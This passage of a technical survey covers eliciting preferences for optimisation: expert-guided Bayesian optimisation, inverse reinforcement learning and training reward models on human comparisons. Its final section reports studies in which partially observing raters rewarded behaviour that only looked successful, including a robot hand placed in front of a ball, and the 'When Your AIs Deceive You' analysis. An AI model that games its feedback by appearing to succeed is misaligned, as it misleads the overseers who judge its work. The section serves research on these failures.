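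Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, tested a similar method with a real expert. They searched a library of 100,000 molecules for drugs that act on EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. Calculating how strongly a molecule binds to a protein is slow, so a Gaussian process predicted it from the molecule's structure. A chemist compared 2,200 pairs of molecules in about ten hours, looking at binding strength, weight, solubility in fat and how long each would last in the body. A second Gaussian process learned a utility from the answers, using the logistic choice rule. The next molecule $\ell$ to examine was the one that maximised

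$$\mathbb{E}_{y(\ell)}\left[a(u, y(\ell))\right],$$

the acquisition function averaged over the uncertainty about binding.

After examining 6% of the library, the search had found about 42% of the 37 known EGFR drugs, compared with 22% for the best search using binding strength alone. For a second protein, DRD2, it had found over 60% of the known drugs after examining about 1,200 molecules, while the best search using binding strength alone had found none.

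A weighted sum also fit the chemist's answers poorly. A linear model without interactions predicted 61% of held-out comparisons, one with interactions among up to four properties predicted 74%, and the Gaussian process predicted 80%. This suggests that additive independence fails here.

The evidence comes from one chemist and one or two runs per protein. The chemist could also see the molecules' structures and may have recognised some existing drugs. It is also debatable whether the fitted function is a utility function. The chemist presumably prefers molecules of certain weights only because they believe those molecules make better drugs. The answers therefore mix aims with beliefs, as do answers about who should get a heart.

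### Physicists and language models as experts

In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a pellet of fuel. Facilities fire only 5 to 10 shots a day, on a few days each year. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues worked with physicists to choose five settings of the laser pulse. The physicists marked out promising regions, and two of them compared 100 pairs of settings in about an hour. In each round, they chose between a candidate based on data alone and one that also used their comparisons. The surrogate model was a neural network trained beforehand on related simulations.

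This method found the best settings in 4 trials, while the alternatives, including CoExBO, needed 9. A version of CoExBO with the same kind of network also did worse, so the gain is not due only to the network. The test used real physicists but simulated shots, and the simulated physics was changed to imitate the gap between simulation and experiment.

*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* uses a language model as the expert. In each round, the model reads the results so far and names a promising region, with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The surrogate's mean becomes

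$$\mu(x) + \lambda \sum_g a_g\,k(x, x_g),$$

where the $x_g$ are points in the region and the $a_g$ are their weights. The method sets $\lambda$ so that the average prediction for the region rises by $c$ standard deviations. In a laboratory search for a better battery electrolyte, this reached 90% of the best value observed within six rounds. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation and an earlier method with a language model both needed more than ten. One weakness is that the method relies on the model's stated confidence, and language models' 95% intervals have turned out to be far too narrow.

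Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, give the language model a smaller job. An engineer describes in words what a cheap simulation leaves out. The language model then compares pairs of designs and judges which needs the larger upward correction, or abstains. A Gaussian process turns these judgements into a function $h(x)$, and the accurate result is modelled as

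$$\rho_1\,y_{\text{cheap}}(x) + \rho_2\,h(x) + \delta(x),$$

where accurate simulations determine $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and the remaining error $\delta$. On a battery design problem, this cut total regret (the gap between the best design found so far and the true best, added up over the search) by 61% compared with the same method without the engineer's knowledge. Han and colleagues also varied the quality of the description and the choice of language model. The description accounted for about 93% of the variation in performance and the language model for about 2%. The language model seems to be most useful here as an interpreter of a person's beliefs.

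### When the expert is wrong

Random mistakes by the expert do limited damage. When Haltia and colleagues made the simulated expert's judgements ten times noisier, their method reduced the share of its early budget used for comparisons from 95% to 31%. In tests by Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time still helped on most tasks. Savage and del Rio Chanona have the expert choose from a shortlist of distinct options that all score well on the acquisition function, so even an expert who knows nothing does about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

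Consistent mistakes are more serious than random ones. An agronomist who always overrates heavy fertiliser use pushes the predictions in the same direction with every answer. Haltia and colleagues' model treats such errors as noise, so more answers would make its wrong predictions more certain until trials contradict them.

CoExBO's fading weight guarantees that a bad expert does no harm in the long run. If the expert's model and the surrogate are equally uncertain and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the expert has 48% of the weight at the first trial, 22% at the fifth and 8% at the tenth. In a laboratory with only ten trials, a bad expert would do much of the harm before the weight had faded. The fusion method uses the same rule. It matched a method without an expert on most tasks even when the questions came from the worst region of the search space, but the simulated answers about that region were still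 mostly accurate.

*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* proves that misleading advice can worsen performance by only a bounded amount. The proof assumes that the language model names the same region throughout, but in the actual method the region can change every round. Replacing the advice with random regions slowed the early search.

Han and colleagues' method recovers from advice that is exactly backwards, because the data can make $\rho_2$ negative, but a single coefficient cannot correct advice that is right for some designs and backwards for others. *BO-Muse* (2023) takes the simpler precaution of running the expert's choice alongside the algorithm's, so a bad expert wastes at most half the trials. When only a few trials are possible, this or a shortlist seems safer than waiting for the expert's influence to fade.

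These protections work only for beliefs. A trial can show that 250 kg of nitrogen yields less than the agronomist expected, but it cannot show that the farmer's utility function gives runoff too little weight. To find that out, someone has to show the farmer the recommended result and ask whether they want it.

### When people steer the search

Most of these methods assume that people report what they think, perhaps with some noise. Even tests with people can be designed so that this assumption is likely to hold. In *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022), eight people studied a plot of a function for two minutes and then answered 25 questions from memory about where it was higher. They had little reason to misreport what they remembered.

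Sammie Katt and Samuel Kaski, who also helped develop the elicitation-augmented method, challenge this assumption in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, which Alon, Barnby and colleagues edited. They argue that people form a picture of how the AI works and choose answers to steer it in the right direction. For example, a taster who knows of a better recipe might score a decent one 3 out of 10 instead of an honest 6, because a 6 would keep the search near the decent one. An optimiser that takes the 3 literally will underestimate that recipe.

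Katt and Kaski replace the usual noise model with a choice rule. The probability that a person gives answer $h$ to question $q$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(U_p\big(p_{\text{AI}}(f \mid \text{earlier answers}, q, h),\, f\big)\right),$$

where $f$ is the function the person has in mind, $p_{\text{AI}}$ is what they think the AI will believe after the answer, and $U_p$ is how much they would like it to believe that. In their example, $U_p$ is higher the closer the AI's best guess is to the true optimum. The optimiser works backwards from the answers to $f$, as before, but must interpret each answer in light of the earlier ones.

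On one standard test function, simulated users who steered the AI with an accurate understanding of it helped it reach a much better result than users who gave honest scores. Those who misunderstood the AI made its performance worse. The experiment is small and has no human participants, so it shows that steering could matter but not how often people do it.

The new rule is also harder to use because the elicitor has to know, or assume, both what the person believes about the AI and what they are trying to achieve. The same answers can imply different functions under different assumptions. It may be easier to let people choose the next trial themselves, as the physicists could, so that they have less reason to distort their scores.

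## Inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour

A courier may be unable to say how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid a kilometre of rough road, but every trip they make is evidence about this trade-off. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains a record of such decisions. The elicitor usually assumes that the transition model and discount factor are known and that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s,a)$, with unknown weights $\theta$. For the courier, the features might be minutes driven and kilometres of rough road.

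Inferring a reward function is more complicated than copying what the person does, but it lets an optimiser plan for situations unlike those in the record, which a copied policy doesn't cover. Ng and Russell also argued that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy.

### From margins to probabilities

Suppose the courier can choose between a 20-minute paved route and a 15-minute route with 3 km of unpaved road. They take the paved route on 75 of 100 trips.

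Ng and Russell's original method looked for weights under which the observed behaviour earns more reward than every alternative by a margin. They required a margin in order to choose among the many rewards that explain any behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. But no weights give the courier's behaviour a margin. If the paved route is better, always taking it would earn more than what the courier did, and if the routes are equally good, all behaviour would earn the same. Real behaviour usually varies as the courier's does, so later methods assume a choice rule that allows for variation.

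In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir treated the problem as Bayesian inference. Their method starts with a prior over reward functions and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under the logistic choice rule. Suppose we know that each minute lowers the courier's utility by 0.2, and we think each kilometre of unpaved road is equally likely to lower it by 0 or 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the courier would take the paved route 27% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second. One trip on the paved route raises the probability of the second case from 50% to 74%, and three in a row raise it to 96%.

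Brian Ziebart and colleagues started from a different principle, maximum entropy. Among all the policies whose average features match the person's, they choose the most random one, so that the model adds as little as possible to the data. The result is again the logistic choice rule, applied to the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of each action:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = T \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/T).$$

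Here $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. Ramachandran and Amir use the value of the best action instead, so in their model a person who makes a mistake now expects to choose perfectly at every later step.

To fit the weights, we maximise the likelihood $L(\theta)$, which is the product of the probabilities $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ of all the observed actions. At $T = 1$, the gradient of its logarithm, per observed sequence, is

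$$\nabla_\theta \log L(\theta) = \hat f - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\hat f$ is the average discounted total of each feature in the data. If the person collects less of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes down. With a weight of zero on unpaved road, the model predicts 2.19 km of it per trip, but the courier averages 0.75 km. At a weight of −0.7, the two averages match. A kilometre of unpaved road then costs the courier as much as 3.5 minutes.

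In longer problems, each update takes a backward pass to solve the equations for $Q$ and $V$, and a forward pass to compute how often the resulting policy visits each state. In an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes.

### The same model in economics

By the 1980s, economists had built almost the same model, called dynamic discrete choice. In John Rust's version, choices look random because the observer cannot see all of the person's reasons. If these hidden reasons are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the equations for $Q$, $V$ and the choice probabilities are the same as those above. Rawat and Rust describe the two models as nearly isomorphic. Transport researchers have a third version, recursive logit, in which a driver chooses one road link at a time, so the model doesn't need a list of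 every possible route.

The fields differ mainly in what they want the reward for. AI researchers mostly want to train an agent, while economists want to predict what people would do under a policy nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past data are little help in predicting the effects of a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danes' preferences for cars under the existing tax and then simulated the effects of different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on fuel, could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

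A prediction like that needs the right reward, not just one that fits the observed behaviour. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make the same point about transport in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. A reward that reproduces people's current routes may not predict how they would respond to a toll or a closed road.

### What behaviour leaves open

Under the logistic rule, the ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between the actions' long-run values:

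$$T \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

With unlimited data we would know every such difference, but not the values themselves. If each state has three actions, we can infer only two independent differences per state from behaviour, but there are three rewards to find.

The rewards that remain possible have a simple form. Take any function $h$ that gives each state a number, known as a potential function, and define

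$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts that of the current one. Over a whole sequence these terms cancel, apart from $-h$ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does, so the behaviour doesn't change. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell published this result in 1999 for a different purpose, reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards without changing which policy is best.

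Suppose a person chooses once between two actions, with a discount factor of 0.9. Action $a$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to state X, and action $b$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to state Y. The person then stays in that state forever and receives no further reward. Let $h(X) = 10$, and let $h$ be 0 elsewhere.

| | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking $a$ | 0 | 9 |
| Taking $b$ | 1 | 1 |
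| Each step in X | 0 | −1 |
| Each step in Y | 0 | 0 |
| Long-run value of $a$ | 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Long-run value of $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Long-run value of $a$ if it comes to lead to Y | 0 | 9 |

The altered reward gives 9 for taking $a$ and then −1 at every later step, forever, which comes to the same total as the original reward. At a temperature of 1, a person with either reward chooses $b$ 73% of the time, so no amount of data from this environment could distinguish the two rewards. But if the environment changes so that $a$ leads to Y, the later deductions disappear. An optimiser with the altered reward then scores $a$ at 9 and picks it, although the person still prefers $b$.

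An even worse reward also fits perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that we can always set the reward to $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of how often the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. Every state then has a value of zero, so where an action leads never matters. If a commuter turns left every morning to reach a bridge, this reward predicts that they will still turn left after the bridge has closed.

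None of this matters if the environment stays the same. The same paper proves that all the rewards that fit give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition model and discount factor don't change. In the example, $b$ is worth 1 more than $a$ under both rewards. An optimiser that advises the courier about today's roads can therefore use any reward that fits.

### What restores identification

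Economists usually supply the missing numbers by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, often zero for doing nothing. If we assume that the reward is 0 for taking $a$ and for being in X or Y, the choices imply that the reward for $b$ is 1. This rules out the altered reward, which is negative for being in X. But we can't test the assumption with the data. Someone who received a reward of 9 for taking $a$ and disliked X would behave in the same way, and we would recover the wrong reward with a perfect fit.

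Assuming that the reward for one action is known is easier to defend when that action is quitting. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang studied people who read fiction in instalments, who may pay for a dull chapter because they expect a better one later. Setting the reward for quitting to zero let the researchers separate how much readers enjoyed a chapter from how much they looked forward to the rest. Sometimes an average reward is easier to know than the reward for any one action. In medicine, records of past outcomes can show how well patients do on average under standard care, and this average can supply the missing information instead.

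Another solution is to watch the person in a second environment. If $a$ leads to Y there, someone with the true reward still chooses $b$ 73% of the time, while someone with the altered reward almost always chooses $a$. A few choices are enough to tell them apart. But the second environment has to differ enough from the first. If $a$ still leads to X 99% of the time and to Y otherwise, the two people would choose $b$ 73% and 71% of the time, and we would need a few thousand choices to tell them apart.

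Collecting demonstrations in new environments takes time and money, so Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing the environments. It first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then collects demonstrations where the person's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it learned an equally good reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The guarantees assume that the relevant features are known and that the person follows the logistic rule with a known temperature. If the person doesn't follow this rule, the guarantees hold with an extra error proportional to how far the person's behaviour falls short of optimal.

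A third option is to restrict the form of the reward. Justin Fu and colleagues trained one network for the reward and another for the potential function, so that the second could account for whatever depends on the environment. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained only to imitate failed completely, but a robot trained on the learned reward found a new way to crawl. Their proof assumes that the result of each action is certain and that the reward depends only on the state. Neither is true of the courier, who can't be sure of the traffic and cares about the drive itself.

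All three solutions also take the transition model and discount factor as given. The usual assumption is that the person's beliefs about what follows from each action are correct, which economists call rational expectations. Methods that learn directly from observed transitions, without an explicit model, make the same assumption implicitly. If it is false, errors in the person's beliefs cause errors in the estimated reward. Still, the assumptions sometimes hold up. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave.

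### When the reward or the beliefs are known

We can also assume what people want and infer their beliefs from their behaviour. Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. They then used the direction of players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

Suppose a server is one point from winning the game, and thinks that losing the point would leave them with a 75% chance of winning it. If they think a wide serve is $d$ more likely to win the point than a serve down the middle, the wide serve is worth $0.25\,d$ more to them. A server who goes wide 73% of the time, with a temperature of 0.01, therefore believes that going wide adds 4 percentage points to their chance of winning the point. If wide serves actually win fewer points in the records, the server is probably mistaken.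 But with a temperature of 0.02, the same serves would imply a belief of 8 points, so knowing the reward isn't enough to infer the belief. Anderson and colleagues also had to restrict the form that beliefs could take. They concluded that players serve suboptimally because of distorted beliefs.

This works because a professional tennis player almost certainly wants to win. People's reward functions are rarely so obvious in the rest of their lives. For example, if a courier avoids gravel because it is uncomfortable, an elicitor who assumed that the courier cares only about speed would wrongly conclude that they overestimate how much gravel slows them down.

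When we know a person's beliefs, their decisions under uncertainty can help us infer their preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which a person can make two kinds of mistake. For example, suppose a doctor treats patients only if they have at least a 20% chance of having a disease. The doctor must then consider a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If a perfect test showed who was ill, the doctor would treat exactly those patients however bad they considered each mistake, so we would learn nothing about how they weigh the two. Laidlaw and Russell prove that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that they can be identified even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

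### Inferring both from ignorant or inconsistent people

Often neither a person's beliefs nor their preferences are known. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) addresses this case by including the person's false beliefs and inconsistency in the model and inferring them together with the preferences.

For example, suppose someone sets out for a salad bar but stops at a bakery on the way and buys a pastry, although they could have reached another branch of the bakery much sooner. Suppose also that a pastry is worth 6 to them and a salad 10, and that they divide the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1 + d$. At the start, the pastry on their route is three steps away and worth 1.5, while the salad is four steps away and worth 2, so they head for the salad. At the bakery door, the pastry is worth 6 and the salad, one step further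 on, is worth 5, so they buy the pastry. A model that assumed consistent planning would have to treat either the route or the purchase as a mistake. The discounting model explains both, and it implies that an optimiser trying to help should suggest a route that avoids the bakery.

Ignorance can also make people act in ways that don't reflect their preferences. A person who walks to a closed café probably wanted coffee and didn't know the opening hours. Without a model of their beliefs, we might conclude that they wanted to visit a closed café.

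In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine apply the idea to physical control, where a person may be wrong about how a vehicle responds. They found that learning what the person believes about the physics made the inferred reward more accurate. An elicitor can make this easier by first giving the person tasks with a stated goal. Because the reward is then known, as in tennis, the person's errors reveal their beliefs.

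We still need a way to find out what the flaws are. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on many similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. We would expect this from the theorem about planners and rewards.

### When the assumed rationality is wrong

A slightly wrong assumption about how people choose can cause serious errors. Suppose someone chooses equally often between a snack now and a meal ten steps from now. If their discount factor is 0.9 per step, the meal must be worth 2.9 snacks to them. An elicitor who assumes 0.95 concludes that it is worth only 1.7. Offered one meal or two snacks, both available now, the elicitor's optimiser chooses the snacks, although the person would have wanted the meal.

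Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analyse such errors mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan ask whether a better model of people guarantees a better estimate of what they want.

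In the worst case, a very small error in the assumed choice rule can make the inferred reward almost as wrong as possible. Hong and colleagues imagine a person who follows the rule almost exactly, except that if they had one particular reward, they would be vastly more likely to take precisely the actions in our data. When the range of actions is continuous, this exception changes the person's overall behaviour by a negligible amount, but it can still lead us to infer the wrong reward.

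They think that people like this are unlikely to exist, and prove a more encouraging result for the rest. It requires, roughly, that raising the reward for something never makes a person turn away from it after first turning towards it. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and $c$ measures how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. If the model of the person improves, this limit falls.

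The bound can be very loose, though. If someone's discount factor is 0.9 but we assume 0.95, with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula guarantees only that $D$ is at most 40. For comparison, the divergence between choosing an option 73% of the time and choosing it 50% of the time is about 0.1.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. In one, ten people played a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the unknown reward was the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play would misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers moved the assumed policy towards the players' real one, the error in the inferred position shrank steadily, without jumps. But the researchers had only one number to infer in these tests, and they assumed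 away the ambiguity that potential functions cause.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found larger effects in simulations. Assuming the logistic rule for people with other biases, such as short-sightedness, made the inferred rewards much less accurate, both in randomly generated problems and in a driving task. But knowing the type of bias was often enough. An observer who knew the person was short-sighted, but was wrong about how or how much, still did far better than one who assumed the logistic rule. Finding out which mistakes a person tends to make therefore seems more useful than measuring any one of them precisely.

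### People who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that the person behaves in the same way throughout. But someone new to a streaming service will choose differently as they find out which films they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences from their choices, without seeing how much they enjoyed them.

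A "no-regret" learner is someone whose average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn this person's favourite option by guessing that it is whatever they chose last, but no method is guaranteed to learn the rest of the reward function. For example, someone who soon settles on thrillers may never show whether they would choose a western or a documentary if no thrillers were available.

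An observer can learn more from a person who keeps making mistakes than from one who stops, if the person ends up following the logistic rule with a known temperature. Such a person still chooses the worse options occasionally, and the observer can infer from the frequencies how much worse each one is than the best.

### People who look only a few steps ahead

Standard methods also assume that people add up rewards over the whole future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains several policies on the same reward, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps. Another network estimates how far ahead the person is looking in each situation and mixes the policies accordingly.

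They tested the model on 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. On episodes it had not seen, the model correctly predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard method, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, compared with 62.9%. Measures of how far ahead people looked also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

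The new reward function was consistent with the one the standard method had learned, which is the most interesting result for elicitation. The better predictions seem to come mostly from a better account of how people plan rather than of what they want. This is reassuring about the standard reward, at least in these two tasks.

### When nobody behaves optimally

Fitting one reward to data from several people, none of whom is very good at the task, can go wrong because likelihood methods tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a limit $\epsilon$ for each person. They rule out any reward under which that person would fall short of the best possible result by more than $\epsilon$, without assuming a rule for how people choose. The answer is the set of rewards not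 ruled out for anyone.

Suppose three options have positive rewards that add up to 1. Ana always picks the first, whose reward is at most 0.1 below the best, and Ben always picks the second, whose reward is at most 0.3 below the best. Rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 are possible, since Ana's choice is the best and Ben's is 0.1 below it. Rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 are not, because Ana's choice would be 0.5 below the best. Observing more people can only narrow the set of possible rewards.

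Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set can converge on the right rewards even if nobody is close to optimal, provided that people's behaviour differs in the right ways and the limits placed on their shortfalls are close to the true shortfalls. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the upper limit on their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

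The limits are hard to set, because saying that Ben is at most 0.3 short of the best requires a fair idea of what the best is, which is what we were trying to find out. A limit that is too strict rules out the true reward, but loosening it too far leaves most rewards possible. The method also can't exclude a reward that makes all options equally good, so it needs a further rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

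### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Barnes and colleagues, describes the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. It treats the world's roads as a decision process with 200 million states, one for each road segment. The training data were 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation, and training the final model took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

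A reward function suits this problem better than a policy, which would need separate instructions for every destination. Barnes and colleagues can calculate the reward for each segment once, store it, and use an ordinary fast search to find the best route between any two places.

Training was the main difficulty because maximum entropy methods solve the whole planning problem again at every update. The researchers instead applied the logistic rule to the first few road segments and assumed the single best route from there on. Looking ten segments ahead gave the most accurate routes, though only by about 0.2 percentage points over the next-best method, and training was 70% faster than with the standard maximum entropy method. The researchers suggest that this may be closer to how people plan, considering the next few turns with some care and the rest only roughly.

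The comparison with Google's hand-tuned rules was more favourable. Those rules recommended the fastest route, with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The table shows how often each method's best route exactly matched the one the traveller took.

| | Hand-tuned rules | Learned reward | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% | 15.9% |
| Mopeds and scooters, nine cities | 44.8% | 55.6% | 24.1% |

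These figures measure agreement with what people did, not whether they would have preferred the recommended route. The trips came from people who were using navigation at the time, so some were presumably following Google's earlier advice.

Much of the learned reward may also not represent preferences. In the nine test cities, a weighted sum of road features matched 45.5% of drivers' routes, and a neural network using the same features matched 46.3%. Giving each road segment its own adjustable reward raised the figure to 49.3%, and combining this with the network raised it to 50.3%. Most of the 360 million parameters are these separate rewards, and Barnes and colleagues found that they tend to coincide with errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned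 a large positive reward for driving through the gate. This produces the right route today, but it stores a correction to the map as if it were a preference, and the reward would remain even if someone closed the gate.

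## Training reward models on human comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning requires demonstrations, which people can't provide for some tasks. For example, no one can demonstrate how a one-legged robot should do a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses judgements like these. People compare examples of behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimiser searches for a policy that the model scores highly.

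### The training loop

Most later work adapts a procedure from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*:

1. The current policy produces examples of behaviour, such as short video clips of a robot or several answers to the same prompt.
2. A person sees two examples and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't compare them.
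3. Training adjusts the reward model to predict the answers collected so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward.
5. The new policy produces new examples, and the cycle repeats.

If $x^+$ is the example the person chose and $x^-$ is the other one, the third step minimises

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x^+) - \hat r(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

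where $\hat r$ is the model's score. For a clip, this is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step. The formula is the logistic choice rule with the temperature set to 1, so a gap of 1.10 between two scores means a 75% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring example. If they do, the comparison adds 0.29 to the loss. If they choose the other one, it adds 1.39, and training moves the scores closer together.

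Under this rule, a person almost never picks the worse option when the gap is large. Real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. With this assumption, one mistake on a pair with a gap of 10 adds 3 to the loss instead of 10, so it distorts the other scores less.

They trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked about pairs on which the models disagreed. This sometimes worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They thought it would be better to use the expected value of information, as some of the adaptive questionnaires described earlier do.

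### From robots and Atari to chatbots

The first experiments mostly used tasks with a known score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the results.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | As good or better on some games, worse on others |
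| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |

Each comparison took a rater 3 to 5 seconds. 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25.

Human comparisons occasionally worked better than the true reward. In a driving game, the agent seldom passed another car by chance, so the game's score gave it little to learn from. Raters preferred clips in which it made any progress towards passing a car. This made the task easier, but it also means the raters rewarded what they believed would lead to points, as well as the points themselves.

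Collecting new comparisons throughout training turned out to be important. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. (A later section covers what happens when an optimiser pushes hard against an imperfect reward model.)

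*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined human comparisons with expert play. The agent first imitated the expert and then used a reward model to improve. In the same year, Leike and colleagues argued for reward modelling as a general approach because it separates what the agent should achieve from how to achieve it. The agent, rather than the user, then has to work out which actions led to a good result. Developers can also replace the agent with a more capable one and keep the same reward model. For tasks too complex for a person to judge, they proposed using agents trained this way to help people evaluate the next agent.

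Their plan assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data. They deliberately left open whose preferences the agent should follow. Both issues became more pressing once developers used the method on chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, because raters then had to judge long answers on almost any subject.

### What laboratories use now

Laboratories have since changed almost every part of the procedure. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If $\pi_0$ is the language model before this training and $\pi$ is the model after it, the loss for one comparison is

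$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(x^+)}{\pi_0(x^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x^-)}{\pi_0(x^-)}\right).$$

This is the earlier loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the score, so the policy itself serves as the reward model. With $\beta = 0.5$, if people prefer one answer 75% of the time, training should multiply the ratio of its probability to the other answer's by nine.

Another change is to have an AI judge make the comparisons, as Anthropic did in 2022 with Constitutional AI, where a language model compared answers using a list of written principles. Some newer reward models reason before they give a score. One that DeepSeek described in 2025 first writes criteria and a critique of each answer, and combining several of its judgements makes it more accurate.

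Developers also use rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer and often give points for each one. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes how the model uses rubrics to compare its own answers. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer directly, so no reward model is needed.

A rubric with points is a weighted sum, so it has the same weakness as direct ratings of importance. An author who gives five points for accuracy and two for brevity may not have considered how much the answers will differ on each. Rubrics also mix beliefs with preferences. A rule that medical answers should always recommend seeing a doctor expresses a belief about what keeps patients safe, and an optimiser that follows the rule cannot correct that belief.

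### Raters judge what they think happened

The standard loss treats a choice between two clips as a judgement of what happened in them, but a rater can judge only what they believe happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters thought it had succeeded when the hand was only in front of the ball, and their approval trained the robot to do the wrong thing. Most reward models don't represent the rater's beliefs separately, so they record a mistake like this as a preference. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited expertise as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Limited expertise will matter more as AI systems do work that fewer people can check.

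Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what the standard method learns from a rater who sees only part of what happens. They assume that the rater sees an observation $o$, forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about the true course of events $s$, and compares expected values under that belief:

$$P(o \text{ over } o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s) - \sum_s B(s \mid o')\,G(s)\Big]\Big).$$

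Here $G(s)$ is the true value of what happened. If what happens fully determines what the rater sees, the reward model learns only how good each event looks to the rater, even with unlimited comparisons.

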